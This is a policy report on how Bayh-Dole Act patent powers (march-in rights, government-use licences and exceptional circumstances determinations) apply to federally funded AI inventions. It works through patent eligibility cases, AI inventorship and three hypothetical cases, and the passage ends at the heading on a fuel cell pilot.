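# Can federal patent and licensing powers steer how frontier AI inventions spread?

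## Who owns inventions made with federal money

The Bayh-Dole Act, a United States law of 1980, lets universities, other nonprofit organisations and small businesses keep the patents on what they invent with federal money, while the agency that funded the work keeps some powers over how others may use the result. In fiscal year 2023 federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research, including about $42 billion to universities and colleges, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

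Artificial intelligence falls under the same law as drugs and batteries. A federal grant might fund a better way to test whether an AI system behaves safely, or a cheaper way to train frontier AI, the most capable systems. Officials may then care a good deal about who gets to use the technique. How much say the Act gives them depends first on what a patent does.

### What a patent lets its owner stop

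A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing an invention for about 20 years. If the patent covers a method, such as a way of training a model, using that method without permission infringes it. The U.S. Code's section on *Infringement of patent* limits the basic offence to acts within the United States and imports into it. A company that runs a patented training method on computers in another country does not, by that alone, infringe the American patent. An owner who wants protection there needs a patent there too.

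In exchange for this right, the inventor must describe the invention in a public document. Competitors can study the description and look for a way around the patent, and readers abroad can learn from it freely.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) explains that anyone in the United States who wants to use the invention itself before the patent expires needs a licence, the owner's permission, and usually pays a royalty for it. The owner can license one party exclusively or any number of parties non-exclusively. A patented technique spreads lawfully when its owner licenses it widely or chooses not to enforce the patent, and it stays with one firm when the owner has promised that firm exclusivity.

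Title is ownership of an invention and of the patents on it. Under American law, title first belongs to the inventor, who has usually agreed to transfer it to an employer. The Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* that the Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically give a university title. The Act only determines whether the university's or the government's claim comes first once the university has acquired the invention from its inventor.

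### Federal inventions before 1980

Until 1980 the government generally took title to inventions it funded. When Congress debated the Bayh-Dole bill, agencies had 26 different policies on the results of the research they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2012). An agency typically owned the patent and offered non-exclusive licences to interested firms. Agencies almost never granted exclusive licences, which required a long and cumbersome process, according to *Exploring the role of R&D collaborations and non-patent IP policies* (2022).

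Critics of this arrangement argued that turning an invention into a product costs a company much more than the research, and that a company will not spend that money if a competitor can get the same licence as soon as the product sells. They pointed out that federal agencies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of their roughly 28,000 patents, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of the small group in which the government had let companies keep title. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1998) repeats both figures.

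That comparison is weaker than it looks. In *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Abdulla and Corrigan (2023) trace the 5 per cent figure to a Commerce Department official's 1976 testimony and note that it was hard to corroborate. So, Sampat and colleagues (2008) raise a more serious objection in *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* They say that most of the 28,000 patents came from defence research and that the firms that did the research had already declined to own them. If so, the comparison is between patents that companies wanted and patents that companies had passed over, and one would expect a gap under any ownership rule.

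Exclusivity was also unnecessary for some important inventions. Industry quickly adopted recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing technique at the root of modern biotechnology, even though no firm held an exclusive licence to the Cohen-Boyer patents on it. So and colleagues cite estimates that the patents contributed to 2,442 products and $35 billion in sales. They add that patents and exclusive licences matter much less in information technology than in pharmaceuticals. This matters for AI because the argument for exclusivity depends on how much somebody must spend after the invention to make it useful, and a software method may need far less spending than a drug.

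Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, also objected on principle. He told Congress in 1979 that the public had paid for these inventions and that any citizen should be free to use them. Congress decided otherwise. President Kennedy had already widened contractor ownership in a 1963 memorandum, on condition that contractors brought their inventions into practical use or licensed them on reasonable terms. The *Digital Library* of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the Act, traces the wording of the government's later power to force licences to that memorandum.

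### The bargain of 1980

The Act works through funding agreements, which are federal grants, contracts or cooperative agreements for research. Whoever receives the money is the "contractor", even a university with a grant. The central term is "subject invention", which the U.S. Code defines as an invention that the contractor conceived, or first made to work, while doing research under a funding agreement. An invention can qualify even if federal money paid for only part of that research.

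A contractor may "elect title" to a subject invention, meaning it chooses to own it. In return it takes on duties, which GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) lists in order. The contractor must tell the agency about the invention within two months of the inventor reporting it. It then has up to two years to say whether it will keep title, and typically one more year to apply for a patent. After that it must try to get the invention into commercial use and report on its progress. If it misses the deadline for disclosure, election or filing, the agency can take title.

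The Act also favours American industry. A university that gives a firm the exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the United States must normally require the firm to manufacture substantially in the country. Universities must also generally give small businesses priority in licensing and share royalties with the inventors. Large companies work under much the same terms, which come from a 1987 executive order rather than the Act itself.

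Recipients of federal money do not always want title to their inventions. GAO found that they kept title to about 56 per cent of the inventions they disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, declined it for 21 per cent, and were still deciding on another 18 per cent. They cited low commercial potential in 72 per cent of the cases where they declined. A safety technique, meaning a method for making AI systems behave as intended or for detecting when they do not, could easily fall into that group, since it may be very valuable to the public but have few paying customers. The government can take title when a recipient declines it, but GAO's 1998 review found that agencies generally did not try to license inventions that universities had given up. An unlicensed technique can still spread, because anyone may use a published method that nobody has patented.

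The terms of the bargain are in dispute again. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents (Zhang, 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). Supporters of the Act replied that Congress had considered profit-sharing in early drafts and dropped it because agencies thought it would deter licensing. According to *OMB grant reforms put commercialization pipeline at risk, stakeholders warn* (Ritti, 2026), a planned rewrite of the federal grant rules would not change the Act itself.

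### The powers the agency keeps

An agency can change the standard patent terms before it makes an award by issuing an exceptional circumstances determination, a written finding that limiting or removing the contractor's right to title would better serve the Act's objectives. The Department of Energy's *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances (DECs)* page lists ten of these, on subjects including quantum information science, cybersecurity and "sensitive technology".

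The agency that funded an invention can "march in", which means ordering the owner or exclusive licensee to license another responsible applicant on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. To march in, it needs one of four grounds, which concern failure to bring the invention into practical use, unmet health or safety needs, unmet requirements for public use, and breach of the rule on US manufacture. No agency has ever completed a march-in.

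Whenever a contractor keeps title to an invention, the government receives a free, permanent, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use it for its own purposes, including through firms working on its behalf. The licence gives no rights to anyone else. *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (2021) notes that the owner remains free to license other parties or refuse them.

### Spreading a technique or restricting it

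Some policymakers may want to use these powers to spread a technique as widely as possible, such as a test that every AI developer ought to run. Others may want to keep a technique from certain users, such as a foreign government or a company that works for one.

The powers are much better suited to spreading inventions than to restricting them. March-in adds a licensee and the government-use licence adds the government and its suppliers, but neither takes permission away from anybody. Only the determination can work in both directions, because an agency that owns a patent can license everyone or choose its licensees. Even then, the legal test favours spreading, because a determination must serve objectives that include free competition, public availability and the commercialisation of inventions made in the United States by American industry and labour. An official who wants to restrict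 a technique has to rely mostly on the last of these, unless the separate exception for protecting intelligence activities applies.

In 2024 Paul Dabbar and Ted Garrish, who both later joined the Trump administration, proposed using march-in rights to prevent Chinese entities from illegally appropriating federally funded discoveries, Zhang reports. This probably wouldn't work in most cases, because a march-in results in one more licence, and a company in China that copies the published method at home needs no American licence. The ground for marching in that comes closest to fitting the proposal is breach of the manufacturing rule, which could matter if an exclusive licensee had moved production abroad.

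### Three invented cases

The differences are easier to follow with particular inventions in view, so the same three cases, all invented, recur from here on.

In **Case A**, a university team uses a federal grant to develop a method for detecting when AI models deceive their users. The university discloses the invention, elects title, patents the method and licenses it exclusively to one firm. Other AI developers and the independent evaluators who test models cannot use it in the United States without the consent of the university or the firm, depending on the terms of the licence. Officials want all of them to be able to use it. Of the three inventions, this one fits the Act best, yet the Act encouraged the university to grant the exclusive licence that now limits access.

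In **Case B**, a frontier AI company develops a new training method at its own expense, and officials would like its competitors to adopt it. Because there is no funding agreement, the method is not a subject invention and none of the three powers applies. A separate statute lets the government use any US patent for its own purposes and pay compensation, but that would not make the method available to competitors. Most AI patents also come from work without federal funding. Abdulla and Corrigan found that federally funded work accounted for less than 3 per cent of the AI patents granted in the United States in 2020, down from 11 per cent in 1989. Their count relies on patent holders disclosing federal support, which some fail to do, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

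In **Case C**, officials want to restrict an invention instead of spreading it. Researchers in an Energy Department programme discover an algorithm that sharply cuts the cost of training large AI models, and the officials would like to keep it from rivals abroad. The contractor might be a company, a university or a nonprofit organisation that runs one of the department's laboratories. Such nonprofits have been able to keep title to most of their inventions since 1984. The algorithm is a subject invention, but marching in would only create another licensee. The officials' best hope is whatever terms the department attached to the award before anyone knew the algorithm existed. The department has set such terms for quantum information science, a neighbouring field. Under a 2020 determination, it can take ownership of patents in that field if the contractor does not meet certain requirements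 for manufacturing in the United States.

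## Checking whether an AI invention is covered

Before an agency can use any of these powers, it must establish that the invention is a subject invention. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the government-wide rules under the Act. Its 2023 draft guidance on march-in describes this as a complex and intensive search for facts about who paid for the research and how it led to the invention, according to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026).

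The search involves four questions, which are best asked in order because an early "no" often makes the later ones irrelevant.

| Question | What a "no" means |
|---|---|
| Did a federal grant, contract or cooperative agreement pay for any of the research? | The Act does not apply. Officials have only the terms of whatever other agreement exists, plus the powers that reach every US patent. |
| Did someone conceive the invention, or first make it work, during that research? | The invention stays outside the Act, even if its owner holds other federal awards. |
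| Does the contractor own it? | This depends on the reason. If an outsider owns it, the Act does not reach the outsider's rights. If the contractor declined title or missed a deadline, the agency can take title. |
| Is there a patent in force? | There is nothing to license. Anyone can use a published method, and a secret one stays secret. |

### Was there a funding agreement?

Most frontier AI falls outside the Act. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly with investors' money and their own revenue, and the Act gives the government no rights in a training method developed with that money. Selling the model to a federal agency doesn't change this, because the Act covers only inventions made under a funding agreement, which has to pay for research or development work.

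Coverage is less obvious when the government pays a frontier company to build something new. In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, although the announcement (CDAO, 2025) used the phrase "contract awards", which sounds like a funding agreement. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that OpenAI's award was the same kind of agreement as Anthropic's, with $1.9 million committed at the start and work planned through July 2026.

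An other transaction agreement is a flexible research or prototype deal that is legally not a grant, a cooperative agreement or an ordinary procurement contract. Congress allowed these deals partly to attract companies that avoid normal federal contracts, and patent terms are one of the things those companies dislike. The Act does not automatically apply to these agreements. Instead, the two sides negotiate their own patent clause, which can copy, weaken or omit the Act's terms. Whether the government could march in on something Anthropic or OpenAI invented under these awards therefore depends on that clause. The announcement doesn't specify the type of agreement for Google and xAI. CDAO called all four awards contracts, so that word doesn't show which type they have.

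The Energy Department is an exception to the rule that large companies get much the same terms as universities. Older statutes give the government title to what a large company invents under a contract with the department, unless the department waives its claim. In its 2021 determination on science and energy technologies, the department notes that the Act gives large companies no right to elect title under those statutes. It adds that the Act does not apply to its Technology Investment Agreements, which are a kind of other transaction. So an invention can fall outside the Act's standard terms and leave the government with more control than usual, because the department starts as the owner and decides what to give away.

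Another exception is that an invention made under an award primarily for educational purposes may not be a subject invention, according to GAO. This could easily come up in AI, where doctoral students do much of the university research and some hold federal fellowships. If the student's supervisor also has a federal research grant for the same project, that grant may bring the invention back under the Act.

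### Did the invention come out of the funded work?

Under patent law, an inventor conceives an invention when they form a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it will operate in practice. The invention is first made to work, or "actually reduced to practice" in the statute's language, when someone builds it or carries it out and finds that it does its job. Filing a patent application does not count as making it work. The Act covers the invention if either event happens during the funded work.

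Suppose that in June, on her own time, a professor thinks of a way to monitor AI models. A federal grant starts in September, and in November the code catches a deceptive model for the first time, on computers that the grant paid for. The method is a subject invention. If she'd had it working in August, the Act would have covered only new inventions she made under the grant, not the original method.

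Under the regulations, a laboratory can run a privately funded project alongside a closely related federal one without bringing it under the Act. The private project must fall outside the planned and committed activities of the federal project and not distract from them. The regulations give the example of a government project that seeks scientific understanding of a field and an industry project that turns the new knowledge into usable technology. A university that wants an AI company to sponsor research has good reason to separate its federal and private projects carefully.

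Building on federally funded science does not bring a company under the Act either. If a university team invents a training method with a grant and a company develops a better version with its own money, only the university's method is a subject invention. The company might still need a licence from the university, so officials could have some influence over the older method but none over the newer one.

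### Does the contractor own it?

Title starts with the inventor, so a university's ownership depends on the paperwork that transfers it. Stanford lost *Stanford v. Roche* because of its paperwork.

Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford, had signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. Stanford then arranged for him to work at Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus had him sign a form that immediately assigned to the company whatever he invented as a result of his access to Cetus. Back at Stanford, he and his colleagues tested a way of measuring HIV in blood, partly with federal money, and the university patented it. Roche acquired the relevant part of Cetus's business and sold HIV test kits, and Stanford sued Roche.

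The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, found that Stanford's form contained a promise to transfer rights in the future, while the Cetus form transferred them immediately. That made Roche a co-owner, so Stanford could not sue it for infringement. Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act had given it title anyway because of the federal funding. In 2011 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The Act covers an invention "of the contractor", which the Court read to mean one that the contractor owns.

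AI researchers often move between universities and companies. A doctoral student might sketch a technique during a summer at an AI company, after signing a form like the one at Cetus, and finish it in a federally funded laboratory in the autumn. The company could then own a share of any patent. Under American law, each co-owner of a patent can use the invention and license it to others without the other owners' consent, unless they have agreed otherwise. This may help officials who want the technique to spread, but it makes restricting it much harder.

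Since 2018, federal rules have required contractors to have employees agree in writing to assign subject inventions to the contractor. This makes a repeat of Holodniy's case less likely, but the wording still matters because another employer's form that assigns rights immediately can take priority over a promise to assign them later.

A contractor can also lose an invention it properly owned. Campbell Plastics, a small company, developed gas mask parts for the Army and described its work piecemeal in progress reports, but never filed the required disclosure form. The Army took title, and the Federal Circuit upheld that decision in 2004. An agency that discovers a late or missing disclosure of an AI technique may therefore be able to take ownership of the invention, which is a much stronger power than march-in.

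Finding out who will own an invention may take some time. GAO's *Funding Recipients Keep Most Federally Funded Inventions, but Some Cited Reporting Challenges* (2026) reports that, at the time of GAO's review, recipients were still deciding whether to keep about 38 per cent of the inventions they disclosed in fiscal year 2024. Recipients can ask for more time, and NIST officials told GAO that the rules don't limit how much. Newer methods may replace an AI method during a wait of two or three years.

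### Is there a patent in force?

The Act defines an invention as anything that "is or may be patentable", so a technique can be a subject invention, and the contractor must report it, even before anyone applies for a patent. But an agency that marches in orders someone to license a patent, so the order would have no effect without one.

Many AI techniques are never patented because their inventors publish them first. An inventor in the United States has one year after publishing to file an application, and most other countries allow no such delay. If a university misses the American deadline, anyone in the country can use the method without a license from the university. This helps an official who wants a safety test to spread, and it costs nothing. The loss of patent rights is permanent, though, so an official who wants to restrict the method can no longer do so through patents.

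Other techniques never get a patent because their owners keep them secret. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, found that AI developers combined patents, trade secrets and open release. Large companies built up patents mostly to deter rivals from suing, since they could sue back. Unlike the owner of a trade secret, a patent owner must describe the invention publicly and pay fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant to keep it in force. Leading companies published much more of their best work in the period the paper covers than they do now, so their account probably understates how much secrecy matters at the frontier.

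Firms in other fields also go without patents. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the firms doing research patent their innovations, and that some firms leave their most important ones unpatented because patents expire.

Much of the value of a frontier model also lies in things that a patent doesn't cover. A company can protect its training data and its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, by keeping them on its own computers. Federal contracts may give the government rights in software and data, but those are separate from the patent rights in the Act. If an agency forced a licence on a patented training method, that licence would not give anyone the model that the method produced.

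Finally, the patent may have expired, or lapsed early because its owner stopped paying the fees.

### Will the patent survive a challenge?

An AI method faces a hurdle to patenting that most drugs do not, because American patent law excludes abstract ideas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Courts now first ask whether the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers, are directed to an abstract idea. If so, they ask whether the claims add an "inventive concept" that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself.

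The leading case on machine learning is *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to draw up television network maps and event schedules. The Federal Circuit held that patents are ineligible if they merely apply generic machine learning to new kinds of data, without disclosing an improvement to the machine learning models. The court did not rule out patents on better machine learning. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

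A university lost under the same rule in February 2026, in the Federal Circuit's *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026). Its patent covered a way for computers to answer questions in ordinary language by drawing on information about past queries, a technique called case-based reasoning. Rensselaer argued that nobody had used case-based reasoning in language processing before. The court replied that novelty is a separate requirement and that moving an established AI technique into a new field is still abstract. Putting the case information in a database did not help, because the patent itself described such databases as well known. The opinion does not bind later courts, but it straightforwardly applies *Recentive*, which does bind them.

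The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in July 2026 for dental patents that used generic deep learning, but it did not generally bar patents on deep learning inventions (Morgan Lewis, *All Bark, No Bite*, 2026). The Supreme Court has shown no interest in changing direction, and it denied two more petitions about computer-related inventions on 16 November 2026 (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

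The Patent Office has become friendlier to AI patents. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, decided in September 2025, a review panel threw out a finding that claims to a method for training one model on several tasks without losing its earlier abilities were ineligible for a patent. The panel faulted the original decision for judging the claims at too high a level of generality, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Adds Desjardins to MPEP Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance*. A separate rejection of the claims for obviousness stayed in place. That November, the director made the decision binding on all the office's examiners and its appeal board (Carey 2025, *Desjardins Decision Made Precedential*). A month later, the office announced matching changes to its examiners' manual, including on how to treat claimed improvements to machine-learning models (USPTO 2025).

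These decisions bind the Patent Office but not the courts, so a judge can invalidate an AI method patent that an examiner granted. The patents most at risk are those that claim the use of a standard model on a new problem. A claim on a better way of training or operating the model is safer under both *Recentive* and *Desjardins*. A university that patents a safety technique would therefore do better to claim exactly how the method changes or reads a model than to claim the use of AI to detect lying.

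In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, recipients cited unpatentability as their reason for about 10 per cent of the federally funded inventions they chose not to own. This figure is little help in judging how often the problem was an abstract idea, because the reporting system lets recipients choose "not novel", "obvious" or "not useful" but has no option for an abstract idea.

### When an AI system does the inventing

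Patent law also requires a human inventor. The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI system cannot be an inventor. Cases in which a person and an AI system work together are harder.

The Patent Office's November 2025 guidance treats an AI system as a tool, much like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. It replaced 2024 guidance that required a person to have contributed significantly to the invention, under a test that courts developed for disputes between human co-inventors.

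This favours researchers who use AI to write code or run experiments for an idea of their own. Someone who asks an AI agent for a cheaper way to train a model and gets back a finished algorithm is in a weaker position, because it is hard to say that they formed a definite idea of the algorithm. Examiners generally accept the inventors named in an application, so the problem would mostly surface in a lawsuit, when the other side asks for the laboratory's records and chat logs.

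If no person conceived an invention, nobody can validly patent it, and a university has no inventor from whom to take title. As AI systems take over more of the research, a growing share of AI techniques could fall outside the Act, including federally funded ones.

### How many AI patents does the Act reach?

GAO counted 129,643 government-interest patents, meaning patents that disclose federal support, with application dates from 2000 to 2024. Of these, 13,720 (about 10.6 per cent) concern computer technology, or about 550 a year. GAO reports 5.1 per cent because it calculates the share of technology labels, not patents, and the average patent has about two labels.

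Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the number of AI patents granted worldwide in 2023 at about 122,500, of which the United States accounted for about 14 per cent, or some 17,000. Even if all 550 or so federally supported computing patents a year were about AI, which many are not, they would equal only about 3 per cent of the American total. The comparison is rough, since GAO's figure is an average over 25 years and the two sources classify patents differently, but it is consistent with Abdulla and Corrigan's estimate of less than 3 per cent for 2020.

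They suggest that the federal share fell as AI matured and companies could build on earlier public research with their own money. If that is right, federal patent powers are strongest while a technology is young. Safety techniques may be closer to that stage than the models they test, because fewer companies can make money from the techniques.

All of these counts miss some patents, because some owners leave out the required statement of federal support or name the wrong award. GAO says its total is probably too low for this reason and because it didn't check for corrections that owners made after their patents were granted. It does not estimate how many patents are missing. The counts also include some patents that fall outside the Act, because a patent can disclose federal money that came through an educational award or an other transaction agreement.

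An official therefore can't rely on the patent alone. NIST's draft guidance suggests looking for publications that describe the invention and acknowledge federal awards, and checking whether a named inventor was working under an agency's funding agreement at the time. This may be easier in AI than in other fields, because university researchers tend to post papers quickly and name their funders.

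### The patent behind Google

PageRank, one of the best-known algorithms in computing, fell under the Act. Larry Page developed it as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1990s. It ranks a web page by how many other pages link to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that rank highly themselves. Stanford applied for a patent in January 1998 and received it in 2001. The patent names a National Science Foundation grant and states that the government has certain rights in the invention.

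PageRank met all the conditions while its patent was in force, because the work came out of a grant, Stanford held title, and the patent was valid on its face. Stanford licensed the patent exclusively to Google in return for shares that it later sold for about $336 million. Inside Higher Ed's *Google, Brought to You by the Bayh-Dole Act* (2026) lists Google's search engine among the Act's successes. An agency could in principle have used its powers over the patent before it expired, but anyone can now use the method.

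A patent like Stanford's might not survive a court challenge today. The main claim covers scoring linked documents by the scores of the documents that link to them. A challenger would call that a mathematical idea run on an ordinary computer, and Stanford would answer that it made search engines work better. Both arguments seem plausible under *Alice*. An agency that wanted to force a licence on an AI algorithm might face the same dispute about whether there was a valid patent to license.

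### The three cases

In Case A, the university patented a method for detecting deceptive AI models and licensed it to one firm. The federal grant is clear, but officials should check that the decisive work happened under it, rather than under a student's fellowship or a separate company-sponsored project. They should also read the forms that each inventor signed. If an inventor conceived part of the method while working at an AI company, that company may co-own the patent, with its own right to use the method and license it to others.

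The most doubtful point is whether the patent is valid. If the claims amount to running a standard classifier over a model's answers, a developer could probably invalidate them under *Recentive*, and then every developer could use the method without any action by the agency. If the claims describe a specific new way of reading the model's internal activity, they have a better chance of surviving. If they survive, the Act's powers are available, and the exclusive licence is a real obstacle to other developers, at least if the university could detect and prove infringement.

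Case B is not covered because the company developed its training method with its own money. A Defense Department award would not change that if the method already worked before the award began. If the company improved the method during the award, officials would have to read the patent clause in the agreement. Officials could still have some influence if the method depends on an older technique that a university patented with a grant. But a licence to the older technique would not show competitors how the company's own method works, and the company may not have patented its method.

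The answer in Case C depends on who runs the research. If a large company discovered the cheaper training algorithm under an Energy Department contract, the government owns the invention unless the department has waived its claim. If a university or a nonprofit laboratory operator discovered it, that organisation can elect to keep title, subject to any special terms the department wrote into the award. The algorithm is fairly likely to be patentable because it improves machine learning itself.

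But an American patent would do little to keep the algorithm from rivals abroad, and the Patent Office normally publishes an application after 18 months. If the researchers have already posted a paper, the algorithm is no longer secret. If an AI agent produced the algorithm and no researcher conceived it, the department may have no invention to own, and would have to rely on the secrecy and data terms in its contract.

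## Setting licence terms before the research is funded

An agency has the most say over a patent before it signs the award, because nobody owns the invention yet and researchers who dislike the terms can turn down the money. In Case A, the agency's best chance to make sure every AI developer could use the university's detection method was when it wrote the grant.

The agency would have needed an exceptional circumstances determination to do this. Ardizzone (2020), in *The Federal Government's Authority to Restrict or Eliminate Contractors' Rights*, describes about a dozen programmes that used or proposed one. Most were at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Ardizzone wrote the paper for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines, and urged the government to use determinations for coronavirus tests,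 treatments and vaccines.

### The legal test

Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, an agency can restrict or eliminate a contractor's right to keep title to an invention "in exceptional circumstances", if it determines that doing so "will better promote the policy and objectives" of the Bayh-Dole Act. The Act does not define exceptional circumstances. In its determinations, the Energy Department mainly argues that the changed terms would serve the Act's objectives better than the standard ones.

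Under this wording, an agency can let the contractor keep title but require it to license others, take title itself, or prevent anyone from patenting the results.

Besides competition and public availability, the objectives in the U.S. Code (2012) include avoiding undue burdens on future research and protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use" of inventions. They do not include safety, so an official who wants a determination for AI safety research can't simply argue that AI is dangerous. A better argument is that an exclusive licence could easily leave only one developer allowed to run a test for deceptive models, in which case the test would do the public little good.

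### Writing the determination

The regulation on these determinations, published by the legal reference site FindLaw, requires an agency to write down the facts that make the circumstances exceptional before it uses the exception. The agency must also explain "with specificity" how the new terms would better achieve the Act's objectives. It then gives the contractor, or anyone it is considering for the award, a copy of the determination and a notice of the right to appeal.

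One determination can cover every award to which the same reasons apply, along with the subcontracts, so an agency could write one for a whole programme of AI safety research. If a large contract consists of separate task orders, the agency can apply the new terms to only some of them. This would suit a national laboratory where AI safety is a small part of the work.

The agency must start from the standard patent clause and make only the changes needed to address the exceptional circumstances. If the agency is concerned about only one use of an invention, it should normally change the terms for that use alone. For example, a bank might use the method in Case A to detect fraud, and a concern about AI testing would hardly justify restricting the university's right to license the method to the bank.

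Contractors must also have a chance to ask for more rights later, because the agency sets its terms before anyone knows what the researchers will invent. NIST's *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023) sets out the current procedure for contracts that use these alternative terms. The agency considers whether its original reasons still apply to the actual invention, reviews the contractor's plans for it, and replies within 90 days. The agency can restore the standard terms and attach conditions to particular uses.

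If an agency cites national security to restrict ownership of an invention, the contractor can still choose to own it unless the agency classifies it within six months of hearing about it. The Energy Department can instead prohibit unauthorised dissemination within that time. In Case C, officials would have to decide quickly whether the training algorithm was sensitive enough to restrict.

The other limit protects the contractor's patents from earlier work, often called background patents. For example, using a university's new detection method might require its older patented technique for reading a model's internal activity. An award can let the agency require a licence to that older patent only if the agency head personally approves the provision and signs a written justification. Before using this power, the agency head must also offer a hearing and find that others need the older invention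 to use the new one.

### Who can object

Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department cannot veto a determination, although commentators disagree about this. The agency sends Commerce a copy within 30 days after making the award, so the contract is already in place when Commerce sees the reasons. If the Secretary of Commerce thinks the determination is contrary to the Act, the Secretary must notify the agency head and the administrator of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a White House office that oversees government purchasing, and recommend corrective action. The agency does not have to follow the recommendation.

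The disagreement may come from a related rule that requires agencies to get Commerce's approval for some other departures from the standard patent terms. NIST says that changes made under one of the Act's exceptions do not count as such departures.

The procurement office has a stronger power than Commerce. If its administrator finds that agencies are using the exception in a way that goes against the Act, the administrator can issue regulations listing classes of situations in which they may not use it. This is not a veto over a single determination, but it could stop agencies from making similar ones in future. When an award goes to a small business, the agency also sends a copy of its determination to the Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy, who has no power under the Act to block it.

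Under the procedure in NIH's *Bayh-Dole Regulations*, the contractor can also appeal on the ground that the determination is contrary to the Act's objectives or an abuse of the agency's discretion. It must give notice of the appeal within 30 working days of receiving its copy of the determination. Someone senior to the official who made the determination decides the appeal. If the two sides genuinely dispute important facts, the agency holds an informal hearing at which the contractor can bring a lawyer and question witnesses.

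The agency should finish its fact-finding within 45 working days of the notice and decide within another 30, about 15 weeks in total. A contractor that loses has 60 days to petition the United States Court of Federal Claims, which can uphold, reverse or change the determination.

The agency can't delay the award or suspend the work because of the appeal, and the contested terms can go into the contract in the meantime. If the contractor wins, the agency must amend the contract with effect from its first day. Ardizzone sees the lack of an automatic delay as an advantage over march-in, where the contractor's appeals can put some orders on hold. Timing also favours the agency. Invention and patent examination take time, so the administrative appeal, at least, should be over long before there is a patent to license.

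### How the lighting programme shared its patents

The closest model for a safety technique comes from research on solid-state lighting, the technology in LED bulbs. In 2005 the Energy Department approved a determination for a programme on which it expected to spend more than $200 million over 20 years. Gottlieb, in *Approval of Exceptional Circumstances Determination for Inventions*, explains that the programme aimed to develop, by 2025, lighting that was 50 per cent efficient and accurately reproduced the spectrum of sunlight.

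In the programme, universities, small businesses and national laboratories did the basic research, while companies that could manufacture complete lighting systems belonged to a partnership called the Next Generation Lighting Industry Alliance. The department chose the partnership by competition and gave it no money, though individual members could win separate grants to develop products. The members told the department which technical problems were holding them back and helped to steer the research towards things they could make.

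Under the standard terms, a university could have taken advice from all these companies and then given an exclusive licence to one of them, or to a company outside the group. The department thought that manufacturers would not help on those terms, so it changed them in several ways:

- The researchers kept title to their inventions, but had to offer every member of the partnership a non-exclusive licence on reasonable terms.
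- The offer had to stay open for at least a year after the US patent issued. Until then, the owner could negotiate lighting licences only with members.
- If only one member wanted the invention, the owner could consider giving it an exclusive licence. The government would never force the owner to do so.
- If a member and the owner had not agreed after nine months of talks, the member could ask a court to order a licence on reasonable terms.
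- Anyone who bought the patent took on the same duties.

The members had to pay for licences to the inventions. LEDs Magazine, a trade publication, explained that a university would have to negotiate a fair licence at a reasonable royalty. Gottlieb expected owners to ask each member for a satisfactory business plan, as licensors commonly do.

Suppose a university received a patent on a better LED coating in March 2008, and two members of the partnership asked for licences that June. One agreed on a royalty by the autumn. The other was still negotiating the price in March 2009, nine months after its talks began, and could then go to court. Meanwhile, the university could give a maker of night-vision equipment an exclusive licence for that use, because the duty to share could be confined to lighting.

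The right to sue is the most useful part of the model. Members had not signed the researchers' contracts, so the department made them "third-party beneficiaries", outsiders to a contract who can enforce a promise made for their benefit. A manufacturer with a grievance could sue without persuading the department to act, but it had to pay for the lawsuit, which probably made the right more valuable to a large company than to a small one.

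The department also tied licensing rights to when a company was a member. A company that joined late got rights only to inventions from research projects that the department selected after the company joined. A company that left kept its rights only for patent applications that the owner had filed before the company left. The department kept a log of projects and the partnership kept a log of members. Without these rules, a company could have waited for a valuable patent, joined to get a licence, and then left.

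The determination was to last ten years, and the department could cancel it early if the partnership dissolved or its agreement with the department ended. Congress knew about it in advance, and a conference report on the 2005 budget supported giving the manufacturers favourable access in exchange for their work. A separate provision required all licensees to make products based on the inventions substantially in the United States.

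The Department of Energy later applied the terms to large companies too. In 2012 it gave up its claim to inventions that Philips Lumileds, a major LED maker, might produce in a $2.5 million project. The department's *Statement of Considerations* for that decision says large companies doing the programme's core research must offer licences to the partnership. But the clause attached to the Philips decision covers only US manufacture. That fits the project, which was to build prototypes of a new LED and so looks more like product development than core research.

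### The fuel cell pilot

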